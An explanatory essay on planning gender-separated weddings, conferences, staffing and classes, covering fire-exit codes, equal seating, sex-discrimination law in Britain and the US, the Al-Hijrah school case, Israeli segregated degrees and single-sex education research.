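A door that is suitable as a fire exit may not be suitable as an entrance. Sending every woman in through a service yard while the men use the lobby would be insulting, even if the route is safe. If the hall has only one decent entrance, both sexes can use it and separate inside. The assistant should also check which entrances are step-free, so that a woman in a wheelchair doesn't find that the only ramp leads to the men's side.

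Many American states and cities adopt the International Building Code, a model code that includes fire safety rules. Its 2024 exit table, reproduced in the International Code Council's *2024 Group A Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2024), allows an assembly space to have a single exit only if it holds no more than 49 people. Larger spaces generally need two. If the couple's hall has three doors and the curtain leaves two of them on the men's side, the 108 women have only one door and the plan fails, even if the undivided hall passed every inspection.

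The second exit is there in case a fire blocks the first. One door would be wide enough, since the code normally requires 0.2 inches of door width per person, or less than 22 inches for 108 women. Two doors side by side aren't enough, because a fire could block both. SGH's *Spark Notes* (2025), an engineering firm's guide to the 2021 edition, explains that exits should normally be at least half the room's diagonal apart, or a third if the building has sprinklers. A women's section measuring 54 feet by 30 has a diagonal of about 62 feet, so the doors would have to be about 31 feet apart, or 21 with sprinklers.

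Inspectors normally calculate a room's official load from its floor area, not the number of guests. For a room with tables and chairs, they allow 15 square feet per person, so a 900-square-foot room has a load of 60 and needs two exits even if only 40 women will sit in it. With rows of chairs and no tables, they allow seven square feet per person, which gives the same room a load of 129.

In August 2009, an arsonist set fire to the women's tent at a wedding in Kuwait. Arab News' *Kuwait bans wedding tents* (2009) quotes an official who said that the tent could seat more than 200 people but had one exit, where rescuers found the bodies. Forty-one women and children had died when that article was published, and the toll later rose to at least 57. The Los Angeles Times' *KUWAIT* (2009) reports that several victims were probably young children who had come with their mothers. A men's tent with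 one exit would have been just as deadly, so the fire isn't an argument against separate weddings. But a host who adds a second tent or divides a hall creates a second space to evacuate, and it may contain most of the children.

Women who have uncovered may also hesitate to run out past the men in a fire. After 15 girls died in a school fire in Mecca in 2002, critics accused the religious police of keeping pupils inside because they weren't modestly dressed, although a Saudi government inquiry rejected the accusation. At a wedding, it helps if the women's second exit leads outdoors rather than through the men's seating area. The host can leave shawls beside it, as long as the stewards know nobody should wait to put one on.

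The couple could fix their plan by moving the curtain so that each side has two doors, or by turning it to run from front to back in a hall with doors at both ends. They could also replace the curtain with an aisle, if nobody needs to uncover, or book another room. Cutting the women's side to fewer than 50 isn't realistic with 108 guests.

An assistant can spot these problems from a floor plan, but it can't approve the solution. Under the *2025 Oregon Fire Code*, which repeats the building code's exit rules, the local fire official decides whether to accept the actual guest count in place of a higher calculated one. The official also chooses which standard figure to use for an area the code doesn't list, such as a dance floor, and can ask for a seating diagram if the host wants to fit more people than usual.

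The fire official must also judge whether the partition divides the hall into two spaces. A row of potted plants does not, a solid wall does, and a heavy floor-length drape could be judged either way. If the women's second way out runs through the men's section, the official has to decide whether that is acceptable. The doors at the far end must also be large enough for everyone who would use them. The drapes or floral wall may need proof of fire resistance. The host should send the official a drawing that shows the partition, because the posted capacity is probably for the undivided hall.

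The assistant should check which edition of the building code applies before it gives any figures. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* updates the floor-area figures for several kinds of space and classes university classrooms for 50 or more people as assembly spaces. The publisher's summary of the main changes doesn't mention the 49-person limit. But a new edition has no force until a state or city adopts it, and many places will keep enforcing an older one for years. Local versions also differ. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1006* (2024), for example, has an exception for railway systems. Outside the United States, the assistant should look up the national rules.

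### Seating at conferences

A conference organiser seating men and women apart usually chooses between two blocks side by side and one block behind the other. In a hall with 20 rows a metre apart and the first row three metres from the screen, putting men in the front ten rows and women in the back ten would place the men an average of 7.5 metres from the screen and the women 17.5. At the women's average distance, text on a slide looks less than half as tall as it does at the men's. An unamplified voice would also be about seven decibels quieter there in the open air, though echoes reduce the difference indoors and loudspeakers can remove it. With side-by-side blocks, both groups sit an average of 12.5 metres from the screen.

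Side-by-side seating can still be unequal if the lectern stands in front of the men or a pillar blocks the women's view. The organiser should put the speaker in the middle and end any screen between the blocks well short of the stage. At the Sydney lecture described earlier, Alison Bevege had trouble reading captions from the women's seats at the back. Seating men and women on either side of a central aisle would have solved that problem without mixing the audience.

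A single microphone at the front favours whoever sits there, and the session chair can't see women behind a full screen who want to ask a question. Each block should have its own microphone, and the chair should take questions from the two sides in turn. Some women won't want to speak in front of men, so the chair can also read out written questions. These shouldn't replace the women's microphone, because a woman who wants to ask a follow-up needs to be able to speak.

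Coffee breaks may matter more than the talks. People in the front rows reach the speaker first when a session ends, and if the speakers then go to a men's coffee room, the women lose their chance to talk to them. The simplest solution is a shared coffee area, with a separate room for women who want one. If the organiser insists on two rooms, every speaker should spend equal time in each, and the programme should list those times so that the visit to the women's room isn't the first thing cut when a session overruns.

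Some people defend front-and-back seating because it lets men watch the speaker without women in view, and some women prefer it because no men sit behind them. Those reasons may be enough at prayer, where a congregation is following its own rite. At a conference, women at the back would have a worse view, worse sound and a harder route to the speakers, and a low divider between two side-by-side blocks would give them most of the same privacy. An assistant should therefore draw side-by-side blocks unless it has a good reason not to.

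### Checking that both sides are served equally

Once the draft is complete, the assistant should compare the two sides. They needn't be identical, because the women may want a larger dance floor and the men may not want one at all. A useful test is to swap the labels and ask whether the men who approved the plan would be content with the women's side. Most faults are visible in the documents before anyone arrives:

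| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| One side has a worse room | It has less floor per person, a blocked view or a video link instead of the stage | Move the partition or swap the rooms |
| One side eats later | The serving order puts all its tables last | Alternate between the sides |
| Women arrive by a back alley | Their invitation or map names a different street, or the route has steps or no lighting | Share the main entrance or use two comparable doors |
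| Women can't ask questions | The equipment list has one microphone, on the men's side | Add a microphone and take turns |
| There is no mixed option | The form offers only "men" and "women" | Add a third choice and set out the seats |

Late food is easy to overlook because no single decision causes it. Suppose the kitchen serves the couple's 25 tables at two-minute intervals, starting with the ten men's tables, then the four mixed ones and then the eleven women's. After the first plate goes out, the average men's table waits nine minutes for its food and the average women's table waits 38. Alternating between the men's and women's tables nearly eliminates the difference and needs no extra staff.

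Men can also get the worse side. At some weddings the bride's party has the ballroom while the men eat in a tent by the car park, and the same comparison will show the difference.

The assistant can suggest that one man and one woman each walk through both sections an hour before the doors open, while there is still time to move a table. They may notice problems that a floor plan doesn't show, such as a crackling loudspeaker in the women's section or a smell of frying from the kitchen.

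## Arranging female-only staff

A curtain gives the bride little privacy if male staff work on the women's side. Waiters, photographers and musicians see as much of that side as the guests do, so couples often ask for women to do these jobs when female guests plan to uncover and dance.

Photography is the most awkward job to arrange because a photographer, unlike a florist, has to be there after the guests arrive. Religion News Service's *Bride's side or groom's?* (2022) describes how American photographers manage at Orthodox Jewish and Muslim weddings. Isaq Hameed, who works in Chicago, hires a woman for the women's side and goes there himself only to give her instructions or when the groom visits for pictures. Fariha Wajid, who photographs Muslim brides in the same area, said those visits are rushed, so an AI assistant drafting the day's timetable should allow extra time for them. In Karachi,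 some agencies specialise in waitresses. The owner of one said in The Express Tribune's *Waiting for a change* that he sometimes had to arrange up to 25 a day in the wedding season.

An assistant can help with most of these requests, but it should notice who is making them. A bride looking for a photographer, a caterer deciding which waiters to send and an employer turning down male applicants may all ask for "women only". The law treats these cases differently, and how much the excluded men lose varies widely.

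### Choosing, assigning and hiring

When a bride wants a woman photographer, an assistant can search for one. The bride is making one choice about her own party, and a man who doesn't get the booking can look for others. British employment law doesn't normally apply, because a photographer who runs an independent business is not the couple's employee. The UK Supreme Court took this view of independent contractors in *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011), a case about two businessmen who had agreed that only Ismaili Muslims could arbitrate their disputes. In the United States, the main federal law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers only employers with at least 15 employees, though some state laws go further.

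British couples need to take a little more care when they hire waiters through an agency. Under the Equality Act, a person who makes work available to another firm's employees can count as a "principal" and have duties towards them. A couple who told an agency to send only women might therefore need a legal exception, and they could probably rely on one if their guests were going to uncover.

A supplier can't excuse discrimination by saying that a customer asked for it. In its *Enforcement Guidance* (1997), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, gives the example of a woman who asks an agency for a white nurse to care for her at home. Title VII doesn't cover the woman, but an agency that agrees to send only white nurses breaks the law. Sex differs from race because it can sometimes be a genuine qualification for a job, but the agency still has to show that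 it is, and a client's instruction isn't enough to prove it.

Assigning existing staff to different rooms by sex does less harm than refusing to hire them, but it can still be unlawful. In the Supreme Court case *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police commander had asked for Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow to be transferred out of an intelligence unit so that he could replace her with a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday hours, a take-home car and her contact with senior officers. The Court ruled that she had to show only "some harm" to her conditions of employment, not significant harm. A waiter whom a caterer moves from a wedding with generous tips to a quiet buffet could probably show some harm. He would find it harder if he worked the men's side of the same wedding for the same hours, pay and tips.

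A caterer that refuses to hire a man because of his sex denies him every shift, including those at events where nobody minds being served by men. Employers therefore need a much better reason to hire by sex than a bride needs to choose a female photographer.

### The British occupational requirement

Schedule 9 of the *Equality Act 2010* contains that exception, known as an occupational requirement, which lets an employer reserve a job for one sex. The employer must show that the nature or context of the work requires someone of that sex, that applying the requirement is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and that the person turned away does not meet it. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* add that the requirement must be "crucial to the post" and not a pretext. Their examples include a changing-room attendant of the same sex as the customers and a female outreach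 worker for unemployed Muslim women, who might not use the service if a man provided it.

Some guests on the women's side would cover up again or leave if a man came in to serve. That is a good argument for reserving a particular shift for a waitress, but a much weaker one for reserving a permanent job with a caterer that mostly serves mixed events. In 1989 a British appeal tribunal ruled against the women's clothing chain Etam, which had turned down a man as a sales assistant because the job included changing-room duties. He could have done most of the work, and his female colleagues could easily have covered the changing rooms. The tribunal was applying an older statute, but a court deciding today whether a women-only requirement is proportionate would probably also ask whether female colleagues could cover the duties a man could not do.

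The exception also doesn't allow employers to dismiss staff because of their sex, so a caterer can't sack waiters to make room for waitresses. A separate exception for organised religion covers clergy and a small number of lay posts. A mosque could use it to insist on a male imam but not a male cook.

With most characteristics, an employer can rely on reasonable grounds for doubting that an applicant meets the requirement, but Schedule 9 removes that protection for sex. If an AI assistant screening applications for a women-only post misclassifies a woman called Noor as a man because of her first name and rejects her, the employer can't defend the mistake as a reasonable one.

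### Customer preference and privacy in American courts

Title VII has a similar exception for jobs where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The EEOC interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, *Sex as a bona fide occupational qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. An employer may consider only women for an acting role when authenticity requires it, but may not refuse to hire men merely because customers prefer women.

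The leading case on customer preference is *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant in 1967, and Pan Am rejected him because it hired only women for the job. The trial judge sided with the airline after finding that passengers overwhelmingly preferred stewardesses and hearing a psychiatrist testify about passengers' psychological needs in the air. The appeals court reversed, holding that an employer may discriminate by sex only if hiring both sexes would undermine the "essence" of the business, which for an airline is safe transport. The court considered soothing nervous passengers "tangential", and Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on some foreign flights. The judges added that Congress had passed the law largely to overcome customers' prejudices.

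The employer won in the Third Circuit's *Healey v. Southwood Psychiatric Hospital* (1996). Southwood treated emotionally disturbed children, some of whom had been sexually abused, and it wanted at least one man and one woman on every shift. It put Brenda Healey on the night shift because it needed a woman there. The judges accepted that abused children may confide more easily in staff of one sex, and that staff sometimes had to bathe children or take them to the toilet. Such a policy can also disadvantage a woman, as it did Healey, whose night shift involved more housekeeping and less work with patients.

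Wedding waiters fall between the two cases. EEOC staff (2002) explained in an informal letter that courts have generally accepted privacy arguments only where bodily privacy was at stake. A hotel spa failed to justify choosing massage therapists by sex, and a weight-loss centre failed to justify choosing counsellors that way. Even when bodily privacy is at stake, courts ask whether the employer could rearrange duties instead. A bride with uncovered hair has a better claim than an airline passenger, because the waiter's presence limits what she can do with her own body. But she isn't undressed, and an American judge might well call her objection a preference, so a caterer there can't safely assume that the exception covers it.

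Kapczynski (2003), in *Same-Sex Privacy and the Limits of Antidiscrimination Law*, thinks courts deceive themselves when they treat most privacy cases as different from customer preference. In one of her examples, a court allowed a retirement home to hire only female nurse's aides, partly on evidence that female residents would refuse care from men and some would move out. She also argues that such exceptions steer women into low-status jobs and reinforce the idea that women are naturally modest and vulnerable. Kapczynski is right that the courts have not found a clear line between privacy and preference. Still, a resident who doesn't want a strange man to wash her has a stronger objection than an airline passenger who prefers female flight attendants, even if both are preferences. Kapczynski takes the fear of abuse seriously, but she would usually address it through safeguards that don't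 depend on the worker's sex.

### Eight waiters for 120 guests

Suppose the women's side has 120 guests and the caterer assigns one waiter to every 15, so it needs eight waiters. The caterer's agency has 30 waiters, 12 of them women, so the agency can ask which of the women would like to work there and fill all eight places without hiring anyone by sex.

The manager should ask the waiters before promising the couple anything. If each of the 12 women independently has an 80% chance of being free and willing, the chance of getting at least eight is about 93%. At 60%, it falls to about 44%. An assistant can message all 30 waiters, explain that guests on one side will be uncovered, and ask which side they prefer to work. If a man volunteers for the women's side, the manager will still have to turn him down because of his sex, so the legal question remains. But few men are likely to volunteer,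 and the manager can offer any who do an equally good shift elsewhere.

The assistant should build the rota for this one event and not attach a permanent "women only" label to a client or a type of job, because such labels outlast the reason for them. HR Dive reports that Security Engineers, an Alabama firm, agreed to pay $1.6 million after the EEOC alleged that its staff database marked some jobs "male only" and contained instructions to schedulers not to give them to women.

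Suppose the pool includes only five women. At one waiter per 15 guests, they can serve 75 guests, which leaves the caterer three waiters short. Even if each woman is 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five are willing drops to about 33%. If the plan needs all five, it is also hard for any of them to refuse.

The first step is to find out when the guests will uncover. If they will uncover only for the dancing, men can serve the meal and leave before the music starts, and a few women can serve drinks for the rest of the evening. If the guests will be uncovered throughout, men can carry dishes as far as the curtain and women can take them to the tables. A buffet would also help, because at one waiter per 25 guests, five women would be just enough. The women should get extra pay if they do more work.

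The caterer could also ask a second agency for help, though asking it to "send three women" would give that agency the same legal problem. Describing the shift and asking for volunteers would be better. Recruiting is slower, and a women-only recruitment round would be hard to defend if a buffet or a different division of labour would have been enough. If none of this works, the caterer should tell the couple, while they still have time to change their plans, that some of the waiters will be men.

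### The shifts men lose

Critics can object that even the voluntary rota leaves men with less work. Suppose the men's side also has 120 guests and uses eight male waiters. If the agency had filled all 16 places at random from its original pool of 18 men and 12 women, men would have got 9.6 of them on average. With separate staffing they get eight, an average loss of 1.6 shifts per wedding.

Male staff lose little work to female-only shifts at an agency with plenty of mixed events. The agency can make up for the loss by offering the next mixed shift to whoever has worked the fewest hours, man or woman. This doesn't help men at a firm that caters only for women's parties, because it has no other shifts to offer them.

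The EEOC pursues claims by men. *Lawry's to settle bias suit*, in the Los Angeles Times, covers a case in which a busboy complained in 2003 that a restaurant company had denied him a better-paid job as a waiter because of his sex. In February 2026 the owners of Kickback Jack's, a chain of sports bars, agreed to pay $1,111,300 to settle claims that they had refused to hire men. According to HR Dive, men made up about 3% of more than 2,100 non-managerial staff over roughly two years. *Kickback Jack's to pay $1.1 million to settle EEOC gender discrimination claims* (Lee, 2026) reports that some of the restaurants had no male servers.

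Secular women's events can run into the same problem. WBUR (2026) reports that the EEOC is suing Coca-Cola Northeast over a networking event for 250 female employees. The company paid for their lodging and meals, and kept paying their salaries while they were away from their normal duties. This gave its own staff a benefit based on sex, which carries much more legal risk than a bride's choice of photographer.

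Defenders reply that segregated weddings also create jobs. Pakistan Press Foundation's *Women waiters who look forward to weddings* describes Shahnaz Haq, a 24-year-old mother of six with little education, who found work through a Karachi agency that trains waitresses. Orthodox families wanted women to serve women, so some of these jobs might not otherwise have existed. But the Karachi trade also illustrates Kapczynski's worry. The Express Tribune found that clients had begun to want female "helpers", who decorate the room and mind the guests' children as well as serving. An assistant that writes the booking should list the duties, so that a woman who agreed only to serve food isn't also expected to look after children.

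### The job advertisement

A manager at the British caterer with five women might ask an assistant to write this:

> Waitresses wanted for a busy wedding season. Females only. £14 an hour.

The assistant shouldn't draft it as asked, because the firm is advertising a general waiting job and most of its events are mixed. The law firm Anthony Collins uses an advertisement for a "waitress" as a simple example of discrimination, and the Law Society of Scotland reports a complaint to the equality regulator about a bar that wanted a "part-time shot girl". According to another firm, Clarkslegal, those who produce a discriminatory advertisement can be liable along with the organisation that places it. The assistant can offer this version instead:

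> We are hiring waiting staff for weddings and conferences at £14 an hour. At some weddings men and women celebrate in separate rooms, and we ask staff which room they would like to work in. Women are under-represented in our team, and we particularly welcome their applications.

The final sentence is a form of positive action under British law. Irwin Mitchell, also a law firm, explains that employers may encourage under-represented groups to apply. The sentence must be true, as it is when 25 of 30 waiters are men, and the employer must still consider the men who apply. An American version should leave it out, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) forbids job advertisements that indicate any preference based on sex, unless sex is a genuine qualification for the job.

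Some jobs do justify a restriction. If a leisure centre needs an attendant for the women's changing room, the assistant can write "women only" and add a line giving the reason and citing Schedule 9. A bride can also post "Looking for a woman to photograph the women's side of our wedding", because she is choosing a supplier, not recruiting an employee.

### Requests for no women on staff or stage

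A client may instead ask for no women among the waiters, speakers or performers. The same reasoning mostly permits this at a private wedding. A groom may choose a male photographer just as a bride may choose a female one, and a couple who follow the Orthodox Jewish view that men shouldn't listen to women singing may hire a male singer.

Suppliers need to know the rules in advance. Ghila Krajzman, who photographs Orthodox families in New York, told Religion News Service that men dislike having her on the men's side of a wedding. At one wedding, a male relative was uncomfortable with her, so she had to ask the groom's sister to take a picture. After another, the bride's father left her fee in cash on a table to avoid any chance of touching her. An assistant that books a female photographer for the whole day should ask who will photograph the men, so that she knows the rules before she arrives.

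Privacy is usually a weaker argument for all-male staff on the men's side. It applies fully in a men's changing room, or when an elderly man wants a male carer to wash him. But men at a wedding dinner are normally dressed as they would be in the street, and the objection is to seeing, hearing or meeting women. A devout man's modesty may be as sincere as the bride's, and that is a good reason to let him choose his own company, but it doesn't entitle him to decide who else may work there.

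American employers have had little success with that kind of claim. Kapczynski notes that courts have rejected the arguments that foreign clients' bias justifies not promoting women and that "high-class" restaurants need male waiters. An EEOC lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that expensive restaurants that hire only men are a more common problem than those that hire only women. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) announced that TCI of Alabama, a recycling company, would pay $2.6 million to settle claims that it had refused for years to hire women as labourers. TCI had also told staffing agencies to send only men. One agency, WorkSmart, agreed to pay $150,000, and the EEOC (2026) warned agencies not to comply with such requests.

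A ban on women speakers at a public conference protects nobody's privacy, because the audience is fully dressed and a man who doesn't want to hear a woman can leave during her talk. The women lose their fees, as well as the audience, recording and introductions that lead to further invitations. A university that barred women from lecturing would damage their careers even more. Men also lose opportunities when only women may speak, but this restriction is easier to defend at a conference in a trade where men already give most of the talks than in a field where women do.

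If a conference organiser asks an assistant to remove the women from a list of 20 possible speakers, it should decline and offer to rank all 20 by expertise and availability. If the organiser explains that one guest refuses to share a platform with women, the assistant can give him a solo slot and keep the women on the programme at equally well-attended times.

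## Planning separate classes in person and online

Unlike a wedding, a course can last for months or years and lead to a qualification that a student needs for a job. Students who learn apart may lose each other's company and also the help that classmates give, such as explaining things, lending notes and later passing on news of vacancies.

Many students are children, and a child can't consent to separation the way an adult can. A nine-year-old didn't choose her school, can't leave it and has little idea what she will want at 18. Her parents decide for her and usually know her better than anyone else, but she will live with the result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an adult's own choice. Her opinion should also count, and should count more as she gets older.

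An assistant can still help parents compare girls' schools, which are legal and common in Britain. A request from a mixed school to keep boys and girls apart all day is different, and the Al-Hijrah case is the best guide to it.

### The Al-Hijrah School case

Al-Hijrah was a state-funded Islamic school in Birmingham for pupils aged 4 to 16. From Year 5, it separated boys and girls completely, including in school clubs. According to the Court of Appeal's *HM Chief Inspector of Education v Interim Executive Board of Al-Hijrah School* (2017), boys and girls had the same curriculum and facilities. The school was open about the policy, which it regarded as a religious duty.

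Inspectors from Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, had visited before without objecting to the policy. When they returned in June 2016, two Year 10 girls criticised it. One called it "dumb" because she would meet boys at college and didn't know how to be friends with them, though she added that boys don't always behave well. Some boys in her year agreed. An inspector also noted that Year 7 pupils seemed very uncomfortable around the opposite sex, but that is weak evidence against the school, since plenty of 11-year-olds at mixed schools feel the same.

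Ofsted rated the school inadequate, partly because separation limited pupils' social development, and later amended its report to call the policy unlawful discrimination. The school went to court, and in November 2016 Mr Justice Jay ruled in its favour on the discrimination point. He compared the girls as a group with the boys as a group and thought neither was worse off, because each lost the company of the other.

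The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in October 2017. All three judges agreed that the Equality Act protects individuals, not groups. If a girl wants to work with a particular boy, the school stops her because she is a girl, though it would let her if she were a boy. A boy who wants to work with her is in the same position, so the school discriminates against both of them, and its treatment of one doesn't justify its treatment of the other. The judges borrowed an example from a Northern Irish case, in which an employer dismisses a Catholic barman from a Protestant pub and a Protestant barman from a Catholic one. He has discriminated against both men, even though he treated both religions alike.

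The judges relied on Ofsted's finding that complete separation made these children's education worse, and did not hold that separating pupils by sex is always unlawful. The school's religious motive made no difference. Many parents had chosen the school because of the policy, but that made no difference either, since parents can't give up a child's right to an education free of discrimination. The Act lets some service providers treat men and women separately, but Parliament did not extend that exception to mixed schools.

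The judges disagreed about whether the girls suffered more. Ofsted argued that they did, because women have less power in society and because separation implies that girls are inferior. Sir Terence Etherton and Lord Justice Beatson rejected both arguments for lack of evidence. The inspectors had reported no such harm, and no expert had testified to it.

Lady Justice Gloster dissented on this question. She pointed to library books that allowed a husband to beat his wife, to teacher-approved schoolwork in which pupils wrote that men should earn more, and to the girls' morning break, which always came an hour after the boys'. She also thought it was clear without an expert that women lose more when the sexes form separate networks, because men hold most of the influential posts. Her colleagues replied that Ofsted had not relied on the books, the schoolwork or the breaks, so the school had had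 no chance to respond to them.

The majority were probably right about procedure. The books and the late break are evidence of how this school treated girls, but a school could separate pupils without either. Gloster's point about networks is harder to dismiss, but it applies to girls' schools as well, and the law permits those. Al-Hijrah could therefore have split into two single-sex schools, whose pupils would have mixed no more than before. The judges said that Parliament made an exception for single-sex schools, which settles the legal question but doesn't explain why a child is better off in one than in a mixed school that separates boys and girls.

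If a mixed British school asks an assistant for a timetable that separates boys and girls all day, the assistant should mention this ruling and decline to build it. It can help with narrower arrangements, such as separate races on sports day, for which the Act has an exception. It should also check that its own timetables don't make the girls wait for their breaks every day, the fault Gloster noticed. A program can do this unintentionally if it schedules the boys' breaks first and fits the girls' around them. Alternating the order each week would fix it.

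### Separate degree classes in Israel

University students are adults and can choose a separate class for themselves. In Israel the dispute is about how far their choice may affect lecturers and other students.

On 12 July 2021 Israel's High Court allowed the Council for Higher Education, which regulates colleges and universities, to keep gender-segregated programmes for ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) students. The programmes were meant to bring people who might refuse to study in mixed classes into higher education, and then into work. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, the programmes had to be limited to Haredi undergraduates, as an "entry point" to higher education, and only the classrooms could be segregated.

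The judges struck down the colleges' ban on women teaching the men's classes and ordered an end to segregation in shared campus spaces. The Times of Israel's *High Court okays gender-segregated ultra-Orthodox college programs* reports that Justice Hanan Melcer considered the programmes themselves proportionate, while Justice Uzi Fogelman, writing for the minority, would have annulled the whole policy as "institutional authorization for segregation in academia". The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which had joined the case, thought the ruling implied that excluding women from public spaces was legitimate.

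The majority sensibly distinguished between separating classes and restricting who can teach or use shared spaces. A man who enrols in a men's class mainly affects himself and others who chose it. But if he can also refuse a woman lecturer, she loses work, and if the library is reserved for men on Tuesdays, no woman on campus can use it that day. An assistant planning a separate programme can follow the same rule by separating the seminar without segregating the teaching staff, library or cafeteria.

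On 16 July 2026 Israel's parliament voted 52 to 43 to extend gender-separated study to master's and doctoral degrees. Reports differ on who can enrol and where separation is allowed. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Law Expanding Gender Separation in Higher Education and Its Implications* (2026) describes the programmes as open to anyone who wants them "for religious reasons", a phrase the law doesn't define, while Times Higher Education's *Israel’s gender-segregated courses ‘a threat to academic quality’* describes them as open to all students. Ynetnews reports that separation must be voluntary and limited to classrooms, and that the Council for Higher Education must approve each programme. But The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the classroom limit applies only to institutions that otherwise teach men and women together. The Institute warns that "separated institutions", which the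 law also doesn't define, could now separate men and women in libraries and corridors too.

The law's sponsor, Limor Son Har-Melech, told The Jerusalem Post that it "restores freedom of choice to academia". Supporters quoted in i24NEWS's *Knesset approves bill allowing single-sex university programs through doctoral studies* expect more religious women to take higher degrees. The heads of Israel's universities warned of "second-class degrees for women", according to Ynetnews, and five members of the Council resigned. The Institute fears that colleges will again keep women from teaching men while letting men teach everyone. Ynetnews also reports the reply that the law against sex discrimination in employment still applies.

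The argument that separate classes widen access seems weaker at doctoral level, because applicants already have degrees and research depends on working with whoever knows the subject. But a woman who took her first degree in separate classes may not continue if every master's course is mixed. The strength of the argument depends on how many women are in this position.

### Whether students learn more

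Some people defend single-sex teaching by arguing that girls in particular learn more without boys in the room. In 2014 the American psychologists Erin Pahlke, Janet Hyde and Carlie Allison published a meta-analysis combining the results of 184 studies, which covered more than 1.6 million pupils in 21 countries, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Study finds little gain from single-sex education* (2014).

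Single-sex schools often attract children of richer or better-educated parents, so comparing raw results would be misleading. The psychologists relied mainly on 57 studies that corrected for such differences. In those studies, girls at single-sex schools scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher in maths than girls at mixed schools, and boys scored 0.06 higher. A gain of 0.10 would move a girl from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The American Psychological Association's *Single-sex education unlikely to offer advantage over coed schools* (2014) adds that girls' educational aspirations were no higher in single-sex schools, and that there was little research on poor or ethnic-minority pupils.

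Correcting for background is never perfect, so a random experiment is more convincing. *Do single-sex classes affect academic achievement*, by the economists Booth, Cardona Sosa and Nolen, describes one at the University of Essex with 570 students who started in 2010, 202 of them women. All 570 took introductory economics, which had a two-hour mixed lecture and a one-hour class each week. The university randomly assigned them to seven all-female, eleven all-male and nineteen mixed classes, and nobody could switch.

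Women in the all-female classes scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher overall. If the classes made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 8% of the time. The evidence on passing is stronger. These women were 6.7 percentage points more likely to pass the course, or about eight extra passes among the 123 of them. They also attended more classes and were more likely to finish all their coursework. Women whom the economists had expected to do badly gained the most. The results for men were inconclusive.

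The women in all-female classes were also about 28 percentage points more likely to graduate with a first or upper-second degree. That is a surprisingly large effect for 20 hours of teaching, and the study had only seven all-female classes, so researchers should repeat the experiment before a university relies on the result.

An assistant can't infer much about religious segregation from these findings. At Essex, religion played no part in the assignment, students didn't know its purpose, and the assignment affected 8.3% of their first-year teaching. Al-Hijrah separated children all day for seven school years. Test scores don't measure whether pupils later feel at ease with the other sex, which was Ofsted's concern. Both studies also compared people who were in education whether or not their classes were mixed, so they leave out anyone who would refuse to enrol in a mixed class. Those people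 are the main reason for the Israeli programmes.

Booth and colleagues cite Jackson (2012), who found that the girls who benefit from single-sex schools are the ones who wanted to attend one. If adults are similar, a college should offer separate classes to people who ask for them rather than assign everyone to them.

### What changes online

An online college can run parallel video classes, use separate breakout rooms, or let students turn their cameras off, which is sometimes enough by itself. A woman who covers her hair can then join a mixed class from home without covering. But the teacher can't see who looks puzzled, and students find it easier to stop paying attention. The rule should be the same for both sexes, because if only the women's cameras are off, the teacher will get to know the men better and may call on them more.

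A woman may uncover in a women-only session because no man is present, but if the session is recorded, a classmate's brother could see her months later. The assistant should turn off automatic recording for these sessions, or record only the teacher's slides and voice. A recorded lecture is useful to a woman who won't join a mixed call, but she also needs a live session where she can ask questions.

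Students who ask for a women-only class don't always want a woman to teach it. Some care only that their classmates are women, and others would accept a male teacher if they could keep their cameras off. The assistant should ask whether the tutor needs to be a woman before it drafts an advertisement for a female tutor, which would raise the same legal questions as an advertisement for waitresses.

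### The York University dispute

Online courses can attract students who want to avoid mixed company, and even one in-person meeting can then be a problem. In September 2013 a man taking an online sociology course at York University in Toronto asked Professor J. Paul Grayson to excuse him from a group assignment. He explained that he had chosen internet courses largely because of his "firm religious beliefs" and could not meet in public with a group of women, according to Inside Higher Ed. The assignment involved the course's only in-person session, according to *Why people of faith should be angry with York University* in Maclean's.

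Grayson refused because he thought an exemption would marginalise the women in the class. The university overruled him. The dean's office reasoned that Grayson had already excused a student who was abroad, according to Worldwide Religious News' *Religious accommodation or ‘accessory to sexism’*. The law firm Bennett Jones' *York University, Religious Accommodation, and the Absence of Bright Lines* (2014) gives a related reason: York had advertised the course as requiring no in-person attendance. The student then dropped his request and completed the project, according to *How far is too far when it comes to religious accommodation*. York still defended its decision under pressure from politicians and newspapers, Times Higher Education reports in *York sticks by ‘no women’ promise to male student* (2014). The academic Lynk (2014) sided with the university in *York University Made Correct Call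 on Accommodation*.

Grayson's critics have a good point about consistency. If a student in another country can do the work alone, the meeting can't be essential to the course, and it would be odd to excuse that student for living far away but refuse one who objects on grounds of conscience. The objection to York's decision is that a student's reason for asking matters. Few universities would excuse a student who refused to meet black classmates, even if he could easily do the work alone. The women in the York student's group could reasonably feel that the university had endorsed his view of them.

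York could have avoided much of this by offering a remote version of the assignment to anyone who couldn't attend, without asking why. An assistant can draft that option for a professor or help a student ask for it. The assistant should not quietly rearrange the groups so that one man never meets a woman, because that would arrange the other students around his preference. If the course assesses teamwork, the professor also has good reason to refuse.

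### Online classes for Afghan women

In Afghanistan, women study separately online because the state has excluded them from most schooling. Naharnet's *Afghan women defy Taliban bans by opening secret schools, running small businesses* (2026) reported in November that the Taliban forbid women to study beyond the primary grades, except for Islamic religious education and language courses. Estimates of the number of girls affected range from at least 1.5 million to 2.4 million.

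For *Beyond the Ban*, Reid (2026) interviewed students and teachers who continue despite the ban. One student, Setarah, is in her final year of school and belongs to an online class of women aged 18 to 22. They watch recorded lessons at home, then meet online in the evening, when each explains what she has learned and the teacher adds to it. The school charges about $7.50 to enrol and nothing for tuition, but students must find their own internet access. One of Setarah's classmates walks up a mountain with her brother every day to get a signal.

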